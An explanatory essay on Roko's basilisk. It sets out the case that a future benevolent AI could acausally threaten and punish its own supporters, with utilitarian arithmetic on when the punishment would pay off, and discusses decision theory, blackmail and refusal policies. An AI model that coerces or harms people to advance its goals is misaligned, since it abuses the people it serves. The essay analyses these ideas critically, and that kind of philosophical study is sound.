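# Threats against altruistic AI developers, and whether precommitment can resist them

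## The threat and the decision theory behind it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that does good for humanity as a whole but punishes people who could have helped create it and did too little. In the thought experiment, fear of punishment makes these people help more, so the AI arrives sooner or is more likely to arrive. Some of them already want a benevolent AI, meaning a powerful AI that aims at what is good for people, and they work on it or fund it. Can fear of punishment make them do more than they would have done anyway, and would resolving in advance to ignore such threats help them?

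Roko, a user of the community blog LessWrong, posted the argument in July 2010. In the post, which LessWrong's wiki quotes, he imagined a "positive singularity" in which machine intelligence improves explosively, the result is good, and one superintelligent system ends up in charge. He suggested that this system might have bound itself to punish potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival or its long-run future) and "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to the effort against them. The system would follow coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a proposal by LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Roko concluded that nobody should build such a system. His argument was about donors, but it extends naturally to developers, who contribute labour and probably have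 more say over when the AI arrives and whether it turns out benevolent.

### Threats, offers and commitments

Two drivers, Mara and Tom, meet on a lane too narrow for both cars, so one of them has to reverse. Mara tells Tom that she will ram him unless he backs up. She has made a threat, which is a conditional plan to harm someone unless they do as demanded, where carrying out the harm would also hurt the person making the threat. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses a similar example and points out that the driver has no reason to ram the other car, either before the other driver answers or afterwards, because a collision wouldn't get her through the lane. But she does have a reason to commit herself to ramming him if he refuses, because the threat can make him back up.

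If Mara had promised Tom twenty dollars to reverse, she would have made an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion points out that threats and offers share a logical form: one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does some act. They differ in how that consequence compares with a baseline. In *Coercion*, Kiener describes a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Choosing the baseline is harder. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the philosophical debate, distinguished what normally happens from what morality requires, and used an example to show that the two baselines can give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is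 an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave.

Blackmail usually involves a secret, but writers on decision theory use the word for any threat that someone makes only because they expect the target to give in. A LessWrong post, *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, describes the target as choosing between two options, both worse for the target than if the blackmailer had done nothing, and one of them good for the blackmailer. In a trade, by contrast, the target would be worse off if the other party did nothing than if they made the deal. The post cautions that this "default" of doing nothing is hard to pin down, since it is no longer available once someone has made a demand. One commenter proposed asking what the other party would do if they thought the target could not respond to incentives at all. If Tom were asleep at the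 wheel, Mara would gain nothing by ramming him, so her threat is blackmail. The punishment in Roko's scenario is also blackmail by this test, since the AI would gain nothing by punishing people whose behavior the threat could not have changed.

Tom may not believe her. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out, and Nozick's conditions for coercion include that the target finds the threat credible. Mara can remove Tom's doubt by precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action one might not choose when the time comes. If she accelerates until she can no longer brake, and Tom sees it, only Tom still has a choice. Schelling lists milder devices, such as staking a reputation on the threat or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. Slantchev's *Credible Commitments* (2014) sorts the methods into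 reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling remarks that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the owner of the old car believes it. He also holds that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

Tom can precommit too. If he has already switched off the engine and thrown the key into a hedge, Mara's threat can't move him, and by binding herself to it she only guarantees the crash. Someone has a refusal policy if others know or can predict that he will ignore threats as a settled disposition, and people usually recommend such a policy as protection against Roko's AI. Schelling insists that Tom must show his obstinacy before Mara commits herself, because it does him no good once her car can't stop. If both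 drivers commit at the same moment, they collide. Schelling also assumes that the two sides can communicate. A threat has to reach its target, so a person may deter one by making himself unavailable for messages.

An AI that does not exist yet can't send anyone a message, so any threat it makes against people now must be acausal. In an acausal threat, nothing passes from the threatener to the target, who responds only to her own reasoning about what the threatener would do. Whether this can count as influence depends on a dispute in decision theory, which is usually introduced through a puzzle about two boxes.

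### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's twin

Nozick introduced the puzzle to philosophy in 1969 as Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a version in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor has already left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

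A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome "rather than evidence of a good outcome". So she reasons that B is already full or empty, and that nothing she does now will change that. Let p be her probability that it is full. Taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is more whatever p is, so she takes both. The predictor typically foresees this and leaves B empty, so she gets only $1,000.

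A one-boxer calculates differently because she treats the prediction as tied to her choice. Taking B alone then brings a 99% chance of the million, or $990,000 in expectation. Taking both brings a sure $1,000 and a 1% chance of the million, or $11,000 in expectation. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered this question accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31% toward one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, has 73% of 48 decision theorists for two boxes and 21% for one.

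The same difficulty arises without a predictor in a prisoner's dilemma played against a psychological twin. Each of the two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The twin sits in a separate room and weighs the same considerations in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares give this dilemma payoffs that exactly match those of the boxes, and they credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

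| The agent's choice | Box B is full, or the twin cooperates | Box B is empty, or the twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting (the bottom row) pays $1,000 more in either column, and this is the causal theorist's only argument for it. But twins who reason alike make the same choice, so they can only end up in the top left or bottom right cell. Two causal theorists end up in the bottom right, with $1,000 each.

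Agents who follow logical decision theories reach the top-left outcome, in which both twins cooperate. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT). The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent picks a whole policy, a rule for what to do on each possible observation, instead of weighing each act separately. Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's version. In all of these theories, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An FDT agent facing her twin asks what their shared reasoning should conclude. Both get the million if it concludes in cooperation and $1,000 if it concludes in defection, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of her plays the same role as the twin, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

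Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator causes what the other displays, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation. The two calculators may both happen to be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

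The pink calculators matter because FDT can look like evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be most glad to learn you had done. Both theories recommend taking one box. They differ if a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential theorist refrains, since learning that she smoked would be bad news. Followers of CDT and FDT both smoke, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning and so doesn't depend on what the smoker decides. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), a paper defending FDT, criticises evidential theorists for counting spurious correlations and causal theorists for dismissing as spurious some correlations that should count.

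In formal terms the disagreement is small. Followers of all three theories maximise expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o),

which adds up, over every possible outcome o, how good the outcome is times how probable it would be in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. They part over how to build that scenario (the hooked arrow). A causal theorist changes the act and whatever the act causes, and holds the rest of the world fixed, past predictions included. A functional theorist changes the output of the decision function and everything that depends on it, so in her scenario the past prediction changes too.

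Functional decision theory requires working out what would happen if a function returned a different output, and nobody has a settled method for doing this. A function that returns "cooperate" on some input does so by mathematical necessity, so it is impossible for it to return "defect" on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfactory account of how to reason from such an impossibility. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that box B contains a round square. He thinks the causal theorist is right to take both boxes.

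Schwarz also describes how caring about one's twin can lead an agent to cooperate without any change to causal theory. Suppose the agent values the twin's money exactly as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, the two receive a total of $2,000,000 if the agent cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. If the twin defects, they receive $1,001,000 if the agent cooperates and $2,000 if she defects. Cooperating gives the larger total whatever the twin does, so the agent can choose it without any theory of predictions.

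### How a later agent could reach an earlier one

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor moves first and the agent second. Roko's scenario has the same order, with people in the predictor's position deciding first and the AI punishing afterwards. A case from Derek Parfit shows how an earlier decision might depend on a later act. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this. A causal theorist who reached the city would see nothing further to gain by paying, so she wouldn't pay. She knows this while still in the desert and can't honestly say that she would pay, so the driver leaves her there. An FDT agent would pay on arrival, and the driver can tell that she would, so he takes her to the city.

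Her payment comes after the rescue and does not cause it, but the rescue still depends on it because the driver predicts whether she will pay. A causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to pay if someone in the desert offered her a way to do so. The FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, does not need to bind herself, because she acts as she would have precommitted to act.

An agent who keeps a costly promise even after the other party has acted on it might also carry out a costly threat. The LessWrong wiki illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run later. He will produce things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has Bob's source code and understands it fully, so she knows what he will do in either case before he exists and without hearing from him. If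 she is also certain that he will exist one day, she seems forced to pay.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't carry out the threat. Whether Alice pays is already settled by the time he runs, so punishing her would use up resources and change nothing. Alice can see this by reading his code, so she keeps her money.

If Bob uses TDT or UDT, he can recognise that Alice, by modelling him accurately, in effect has a copy of his code in her head. When he considers whether to punish, he is also considering what the Bob in Alice's head will conclude, much as a player in the prisoner's dilemma considers what her twin will do. Alice foresees whether his procedure ends in punishing non-payers or letting the matter drop, and she may pay if she foresees punishment. Bob would then have the same kind of reason to punish her as the hitchhiker has to go to the cash machine. The wiki says only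 that the later agent can "(seemingly)" blackmail the earlier one.

Roko's scenario puts a benevolent AI in Bob's place and donors or developers in Alice's. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered his argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its code. The two cases differ in some ways. Nobody has the source code of an AI that hasn't been built. Alice can be certain that Bob will exist, while the AI's existence depends partly on the help it demands. Alice would also be content if nobody ever ran Bob, whereas a developer who hopes for a benevolent AI would count it as a loss if the AI were never run.

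## The case that a benevolent AI could pressure people who share its aims

Roko's argument starts from the size of that loss. About 150,000 people die every day, a figure given in *Roko's basilisk*, a RationalWiki article about his post and its aftermath. If a benevolent AI could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each day of delay in its arrival would mean about 150,000 more deaths, and a year's delay would mean about 55 million.

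### Why people who care still hold back

Someone can accept this arithmetic and still spend most of her income on herself and her family. *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, which Roko had posted the previous day, 22 July 2010, offers an explanation. Markets, he argued, pay people for doing what others want, so even selfish people do a lot of good. Donors get no comparable reward. A donor who gives away much of her money takes something from a few people close to her, such as her partner, children and friends. The benefit goes to billions of strangers, who each gain so little that they ignore her. The people close to her lose enough to retaliate, perhaps by treating her as weird or by leaving her. Economists describe the reverse pattern in politics, where a small industry lobbies hard for a subsidy and taxpayers, who each lose a few pence, don't bother to resist.

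Roko's evidence for this was thin, as he partly admitted. He reported that a partner had pressured someone important to the movement against existential risk to do less of the work, and that his own family and friends had punished him in small ways. He also cited experiments in which thoughts of romance led men to spend more on conspicuous luxuries and women to help more in public but not in private. He counted each study as only a small amount of evidence. One commenter replied that partners resent heavy spending of time and money, whether or not it goes to charity, and that people can choose friends who approve of what they do. This reply doesn't refute Roko's main claim, which requires only that the amount of giving that is best for the giver is smaller than the amount that is best for everyone. Roko accepted that someone who gives away about 5% of her income can do well personally, but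 he knew of nobody who had given away 99.5%.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a similar problem in more general terms. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Each person serves her own interests best by spending her money on herself, yet everyone may be better off if they all fund the moral good instead. A benevolent AI seems to fit this description. States often deal with such problems by taxing people and punishing evaders, and a threat from a future AI could work in roughly the same way. A developer who would vote for such a tax might not see the AI that enforced it as her enemy.

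### How the threat would work

Roko published his argument about punishment on 23 July, as a proposed solution to the altruist's burden. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. A benevolent AI would save so many lives that every day of delay is very costly.
2. An AI that gave all lives equal weight would harm a few people if this made it arrive sooner and so saved many more.
3. Fear of punishment can make it arrive sooner only by moving people who know about the AI, could help, and aren't already doing all they can.
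4. So the AI would bind itself to punish these people if they did too little.

The trade-off in the argument is easy to write down. Let d be the number of days by which the threat speeds up the AI's arrival, n the number of people whom the AI ends up punishing, and h the harm to each of them, measured in deaths. An AI that simply adds up harms and benefits does better with the threat than without it if

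150,000 × d > n × h.

Suppose the AI punishes 1,000 people and each punishment is as bad as ten deaths. The right-hand side is then 10,000, so the threat is worthwhile if it gains 96 minutes. But if each punishment is as bad as a million deaths, as very long torture might be, the threat has to gain more than 18 years. A calculating AI would therefore prefer the mildest punishment that still frightened people into helping. This makes versions of the story with endless torture weaker arguments than a version with a moderate penalty.

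Roko also had in mind that the threat could raise the chance of the AI turning out well. With eight billion people alive, raising that chance by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. The same calculation can count against the threat, because frightened people may rush. Getting the AI a day sooner is worth 150,000 lives, but that gain is canceled if the chance that the AI kills everyone rises by about 1 in 53,000. So the argument is strongest for donors, whose money can pay for caution as well as speed, and weaker for developers who would respond to fear by cutting corners.

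The third step explains why the punishment would fall on the AI's own supporters. A threat can't influence people who have never heard of it, or get more from someone who already gives everything. Roko expected the AI to create a world of plenty for people who had ignored the problem, and something like hell for many of the people working on it, perhaps the less generous half. In a passage quoted on the LessWrong wiki, he granted that this would be unjust but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

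Punishing the less generous half would be a clumsy form of threat. Half of the people would always give less than the other half, so the AI would have to punish people even if the threat worked perfectly. A fixed standard that most people could meet would work better, because the AI would not have to punish anyone if everyone met it. Roko also thought that giving more out of fear might leave the giver worse off, because the AI has most reason to threaten people who respond to threats.

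Roko wrote that somebody at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was working on plans for a benevolent AI, had worried about this kind of threat so much that they had terrible nightmares. This is some evidence that the idea can frighten people who take it seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone gave more money or worked longer hours because of it.

### Why an altruist might not refuse

A hypothetical developer, Priya, could make the AI arrive an hour sooner by giving up her weekends for a year. An ordinary blackmail victim wants to keep their money and would gladly see the blackmailer's plans fail, but Priya wants the AI's plans to succeed. If she refuses, the AI arrives an hour later and, by Roko's arithmetic, 6,250 more people die. She may agree with the AI's reasoning, since she too might accept harm to one person to save thousands.

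If she cared about each stranger as much as herself, she probably would have given up her weekends already, and the threat would add nothing. The threat can influence her only because she wants both the AI and her weekends, and because her partner and friends want her to have those weekends too. Fear of punishment gives her a selfish reason to work more, which is the sort of reason Roko thought charity lacked.

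Priya can refuse to give in to the threat and still work exactly as much as she would have if she had never heard of it. Her refusal gives up only the extra hour, and all the AI's other benefits are unaffected. For someone who takes 6,250 deaths seriously, though, an hour is still a lot to give up to avoid yielding to a threat.

### What Roko wanted to do about it

Roko meant the argument as an objection to CEV, not as a way to frighten people into donating. He argued that if an AI that followed humanity's idealised wishes would torture the people who had done most to help humanity, then following those wishes can't be the right goal for it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He proposed replacing CEV with a goal that "can't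 use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people who work to reduce existential risk), as quoted in RationalWiki's article.

Many later readers thought Roko's post argued the opposite of what he meant. Yudkowsky deleted it within hours and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years, so outsiders learned about it mainly from RationalWiki. According to the LessWrong wiki, RationalWiki's editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans, when he was criticising them.

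Roko also suggested that worried donors could satisfy the AI cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to give all their winnings to the cause. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of each donor wins and gives a fortune. But the ticket loses in far more branches, and it is hard to see why an AI in one of those would be satisfied unless it also cared about what happens in the others.

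### Whether such an AI would be benevolent

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an AI like Roko's could be "friendly", the older word for benevolent, or even utilitarian. He argued that torture and threats of blackmail are contrary to common human values. In a later explanation, reproduced on the LessWrong wiki, he wrote that it had been obvious to him that no AI based on CEV would do this. He had deleted Roko's post because he feared that some unknown variant of the idea might be dangerous.

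It is less obvious than he suggests, and a lot depends on how CEV would work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) included the condition that the AI should follow what people would wish if they "were more the people we wished we were". His example is Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts other people and someone needs to stop him, but Fred really just hates Steve, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that, on reflection, Fred does not want to kill Steve.

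By the same reasoning, CEV would leave out any wish to punish slackers that came from spite. But Roko's AI would punish for a sincere reason, similar to the one Fred gives, that harming one person protects others. The example doesn't settle what people would want if they looked honestly at 150,000 deaths a day and believed that a threat would prevent some of them. Yudkowsky had accepted a similar trade in another thought experiment. RationalWiki's article points out that in 2007 he asked whether it would be better to torture one person for fifty years or to let a vast number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye, and answered that torture was the obvious choice.

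But CEV would not consult Yudkowsky alone, and its rules for combining people's wishes make punishment unlikely. Under the rules Yudkowsky described, preventing an outcome takes less agreement than bringing about a specific one. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Torturing a particular group of people for what they failed to do is a very specific outcome, and many people would strongly object to it, including everyone in that group. An AI that followed these rules would probably not punish them unless nearly all of humanity accepted Roko's arithmetic.

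Yudkowsky's reply is fairly strong as a defence of CEV but much weaker when applied to an AI that simply adds up lives, because such an AI would treat torture as one more harm to weigh. Yudkowsky can refuse to call that AI benevolent, and most people would probably agree, but somebody might still build it, perhaps believing it was benevolent.

### Choosing a different design

Yudkowsky also gave a more practical answer in a Reddit comment quoted by RationalWiki. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero, and said that if he had ever expected this from a particular design, he would have built a different AI.

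Developers write the program that is supposed to threaten them. Few victims of blackmail have that kind of control. Alice, in the earlier example, can read Bob's code but can't change it. If developers expect one design to punish them, they have an obvious reason to drop it, which works against the threat's purpose of making that AI arrive sooner. Priya's dilemma also disappears, because she can keep working at the same pace on an AI that would save just as many lives and punish nobody.

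A developer who leaves punishment out of an AI's design protects other people too. Whether a donor today has anything to fear depends on what the finished AI will do. If she can predict that its developers will leave punishment out, she faces no threat and doesn't need to precommit to anything. The design serves the same purpose as a precommitment, but it binds the AI instead of the people it might threaten.

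This defence may fail with developers whose values match those of Roko's AI exactly. Suppose that making sure the AI will never punish its supporters takes an extra week. By Roko's arithmetic, that delay would lose 1,050,000 lives. A developer who decided purely by adding up lives would ask whether the punishments would do more harm than that. If not, she would skip the extra week and let the AI punish people, possibly including herself. If she thought the threat was speeding up the work, she might even design the AI to punish. Most people would find this appalling, which suggests that they share the AI's aims only up to a point, since they want it to save lives but object to some ways of doing so.

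Developers may also fail to build what they intend. Yudkowsky warned that without a technical solution for building a friendly AI, its designer's wishes would be "irrelevant to the outcome". An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argues that English sentences such as "make people happy" cannot describe a friendly AI's values, and that testing isn't enough to guarantee them. An AI that went wrong in a way like this might still prefer to have been built sooner, and nobody would have decided what it was allowed to do to people who didn't help.

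A ban on negative incentives has the same difficulty, because someone would have to define "negative incentives" precisely. A LessWrong commenter suggested a mild version of Roko's scenario in which the AI only rewards people, for instance by giving those who had helped an income of two million dollars instead of one million. Whether this rewards the helpers or penalizes everyone else depends on which income counts as normal, just as the slave owner's offer depended on the baseline. A ban also might not last. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the process that works out humanity's wishes may rewrite or replace itself, so it could drop a rule its developers had added if those wishes turned out to be against it.

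In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI could also be designed to cancel out the effects of anything people had done because of genuine blackmail, so that other superintelligences would gain nothing by blackmailing them. This might work well against a rival AI, but it would be less useful against threats from the friendly AI itself, which couldn't give back the days it had gained.

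A developer doesn't need to commit herself to ignoring threats from her own AI if she decides on the design, can verify what she has built and would never accept punishment as a means. Very few people are in this position. An engineer on a large team has only a small say in the design, and a donor can do little more than choose whom to fund. Both depend on decisions that other people will make later, and some of those people might give in to a threat. Their only protection that doesn't depend on anyone else's design is how they themselves respond to threats. Yudkowsky's angry first reply to Roko proposed such a response, which was to accept mutually beneficial trades and ignore all blackmail.

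## The case that a refusal policy removes the threat

The case for ignoring all blackmail is that a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone who is certain to refuse. The apparent danger is that he may carry out the threat. Suppose a town's new mayor has a guilty secret and a gangster has proof of it. The gangster can demand money and threaten to publish the proof, or he can leave her alone. Publishing would ruin her, and it would also hurt him a little, because it would attract the attention of the police. The table puts numbers on the possible outcomes.

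| | The mayor gives in to threats | The mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The gangster threatens her | Mayor −10, gangster +20 | Mayor −100, gangster −1 |
| The gangster leaves her alone | Mayor 0, gangster 0 | Mayor 0, gangster 0 |

If the mayor decides what to do only after a threat arrives, she gives in, because she would rather lose 10 than 100. The gangster can foresee this. He expects to gain 20 from a threat and nothing from leaving her alone, so he threatens her and she loses 10.

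If the gangster knows that the mayor will refuse, he expects to lose 1 by threatening her, so he leaves her alone and she loses nothing. The mayor is better off because she is willing to accept the worst outcome in the table, and she avoids that outcome as long as the gangster knows she would accept it.

He must be very sure of it, though. Let q be the probability, in the gangster's eyes, that the mayor will refuse. His expected gain from a threat is

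20 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 20 − 21q,

which is positive unless q is above 20/21, or about 95%. A mayor with a 90% chance of refusing would still receive the threat, and would then probably suffer the worst outcome. She would have done better to be someone who always gives in.

Even a mayor who is certain to refuse takes some risk, since a few gangsters may threaten her out of stupidity or malice. Suppose that every gangster would threaten a mayor who gives in, and that a fraction r of them would threaten one who refuses. On average, she then loses 10 per gangster if she gives in and 100 × r if she refuses. So refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one in ten gangsters would threaten her anyway.

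### Schelling, Parfit and Gauthier

Economists and philosophers worked out most of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, American officials negotiating with other governments can hold out more easily if Congress has limited their concessions by law and won't meet again in time to change the law. Having fewer options helps the officials because the other side can no longer get anything by pressing them. Schelling also noted that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone who is too unintelligent to understand it.

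In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined people who can't deceive each other about their dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Such a person would benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats, even when doing so is much worse for him. He could enslave others by threatening to destroy everyone, himself included, unless they obeyed. Parfit's remedy was to become a threat-ignorer, who always ignores threats, even when she knows that this will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller would see that threatening her could only end in his own destruction, so he wouldn't do it. Parfit thought each person would probably do best as a trustworthy threat-ignorer, who also keeps promises even when breaking them would benefit her. Yudkowsky proposed a similar policy in 2010.

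Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it. In his example, two people share a desert island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by making himself someone who ignores threats. Later the bomber forgets this for a moment and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, although he knows that the bomber always carries out his threats, and both of them die. Parfit considered the refusal irrational because it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for nobody.

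David Gauthier disagreed in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He held that an act is rational if it results from the disposition that the agent could expect to be best for her to have. On this view it is rational to refuse the coconut. It is also rational for a country to retaliate after a nuclear attack, even when this can no longer protect anyone, if being disposed to retaliate was its best hope of preventing the attack. So Gauthier's principle can justify carrying out threats as well as ignoring them. Parfit (2001) replied in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that people may benefit from believing that it is always rational to ignore threats, but that this doesn't make the belief true.

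The two philosophers could agree that becoming a threat-ignorer is sometimes a good idea. Their disagreement matters once somebody makes a threat by mistake. Anyone who sides with Parfit will be tempted to hand over the coconut, and if others can foresee this, they have a reason to threaten her. Parfit assumed that people couldn't become threat-ignorers without first believing that ignoring threats is rational.

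### Refusing without an earlier commitment

Followers of logical decision theories claim to get the benefits of a commitment without having made one, like the FDT agent who paid the driver after he had rescued her from the desert. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies this idea to blackmail. In its counterfactual blackmail problem, an AI has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher who has obtained its source code can predict perfectly what it will do. He has written a computer virus that will crash the market, losing him and the AI at least $150 million each, unless the AI sends him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

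An AI that follows causal decision theory will pay. Once the virus is out, the AI can't undo the release, and paying costs $100 million while refusing costs at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not release it if the AI were certain to refuse. He is also easier to deter than the gangster, because he would lose so much himself. Even if he cared only about his average gain, he would release the virus only if the chance of payment were above 60%.

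A causal theorist can foresee this problem. Before the researcher takes the code, she would bind the AI to refuse, because this would cause him to predict a refusal. Soares and Fallenstein suggest building this foresight into the decision procedure by having the agent choose a whole policy, as in UDT. They credit Gauthier with advocating this approach before Dai. An agent that chooses policies refuses to pay even after it has seen the virus. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is observing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

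Choosing policies doesn't help a causal theorist if the researcher already has a copy of the code. In the problem that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the AI knows the researcher has its original source code. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and allows for it in his prediction.

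The AI ought to rewrite itself. The researcher could then work out from the original code that this AI would choose to make itself refuse, and he would keep the virus to himself. But causal reasoning leads the AI to a different conclusion:

1. The researcher's decision depends on what the copy would do, and the AI can't affect the copy.
2. If the copy would end up refusing, he won't release the virus, whether or not the AI rewrites itself.
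3. If the copy would end up paying, he will release the virus, and the AI will lose $100 million by paying or at least $150 million by refusing.
4. So rewriting itself can't help the AI, and might cost it $50 million.

The AI therefore leaves itself as it is. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an AI might even pay $49 million to stop someone from making it immune to the blackmail. It would see no point in rewriting itself even before the theft, because the researcher will look at the original code, not the new version.

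A UDT agent treats the copy as it would treat a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. If its reasoning leads it to refuse, the copy refuses too, and the virus never appears. The table shows what each kind of agent does.

| How the agent decides | Counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, one act at a time | Pays | Pays |
| CDT, choosing a whole policy | Refuses | Pays |
| UDT | Refuses | Refuses |

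A developer might be in the AI's position if a future threatener had only her student essays to judge her by. By causal reasoning, a resolution she makes now can't protect her, because it doesn't change the essays. By logical reasoning it might, if the threatener could tell from the essays that she was the kind of person who would later make such a resolution. But a person is connected much more loosely to a prediction based on her student essays than a program is to an exact copy of itself.

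Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that uses formal proofs to choose refusal. It goes through the possible outcomes of retro blackmail from best to worst: no blackmail (0), blackmail followed by payment (−100), and blackmail followed by refusal (−150). For each outcome, it searches for a policy that provably leads there. It finds no proof that paying leads to no blackmail, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. It finds a proof that refusing leads to no blackmail, because the copy would refuse as well, so it selects refusal and stops searching.

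Nobody could run this procedure, since it requires a device that can always tell whether a proof exists. It may also fail to find the proofs it needs when chance is involved or when other agents are trying to prove things about it. A stubborn opponent can also exploit it. In one game, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the person writes 9, the agent predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no fully satisfactory version of the theory exists.

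### Accepting trades and ignoring blackmail

At a workshop on decision theory in 2010, Yudkowsky presented a model of blackmail in which the outcome depends on who adapts to whom. In the usual version, a baron could reveal his affair with a countess, which would cost each of them 100. If she pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10. The baron considers four plans and works out how the countess would respond to each if she treated it as fixed.

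| The baron's plan | The countess's best response | Result for the baron | Result for the countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair only if she doesn't pay | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Reveal the affair only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal the affair | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |

The baron does best by blackmailing the countess, although revealing the affair would hurt him as much as her. He is willing to make this threat because he expects her to pay. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a superior epistemic vantage because the baron takes into account how the countess will respond to his plan, while she accepts the plan and makes the best of it.

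The countess could use the same method if their positions were reversed. She would work out that the baron blackmails a countess who pays but not one who never pays, so she would decide never to pay. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so they don't determine which of the two has to adapt.

In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky called his policy of accepting trades and ignoring blackmail an "obvious equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The mayor and the gangster are in equilibrium if she always refuses and he never threatens her. He would lose 1 by making a threat, and she would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay. But they are also in equilibrium if he always threatens and she always gives in. He would lose 20 by stopping, and she would lose another 90 by refusing. Anyone who might be threatened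 would prefer the equilibrium without blackmail, but showing that rational agents would end up there takes a further argument.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same comment that a formal proof would have to wait for a better worked-out version of timeless decision theory (TDT). According to LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium or formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail. The article adds that if TDT or updateless decision theory (UDT) did turn out to give in, this would suggest that it wasn't the right theory. Refusing blackmail is therefore partly a standard that these theories have to meet, so it would be circular to cite them as independent evidence that refusing is rational.

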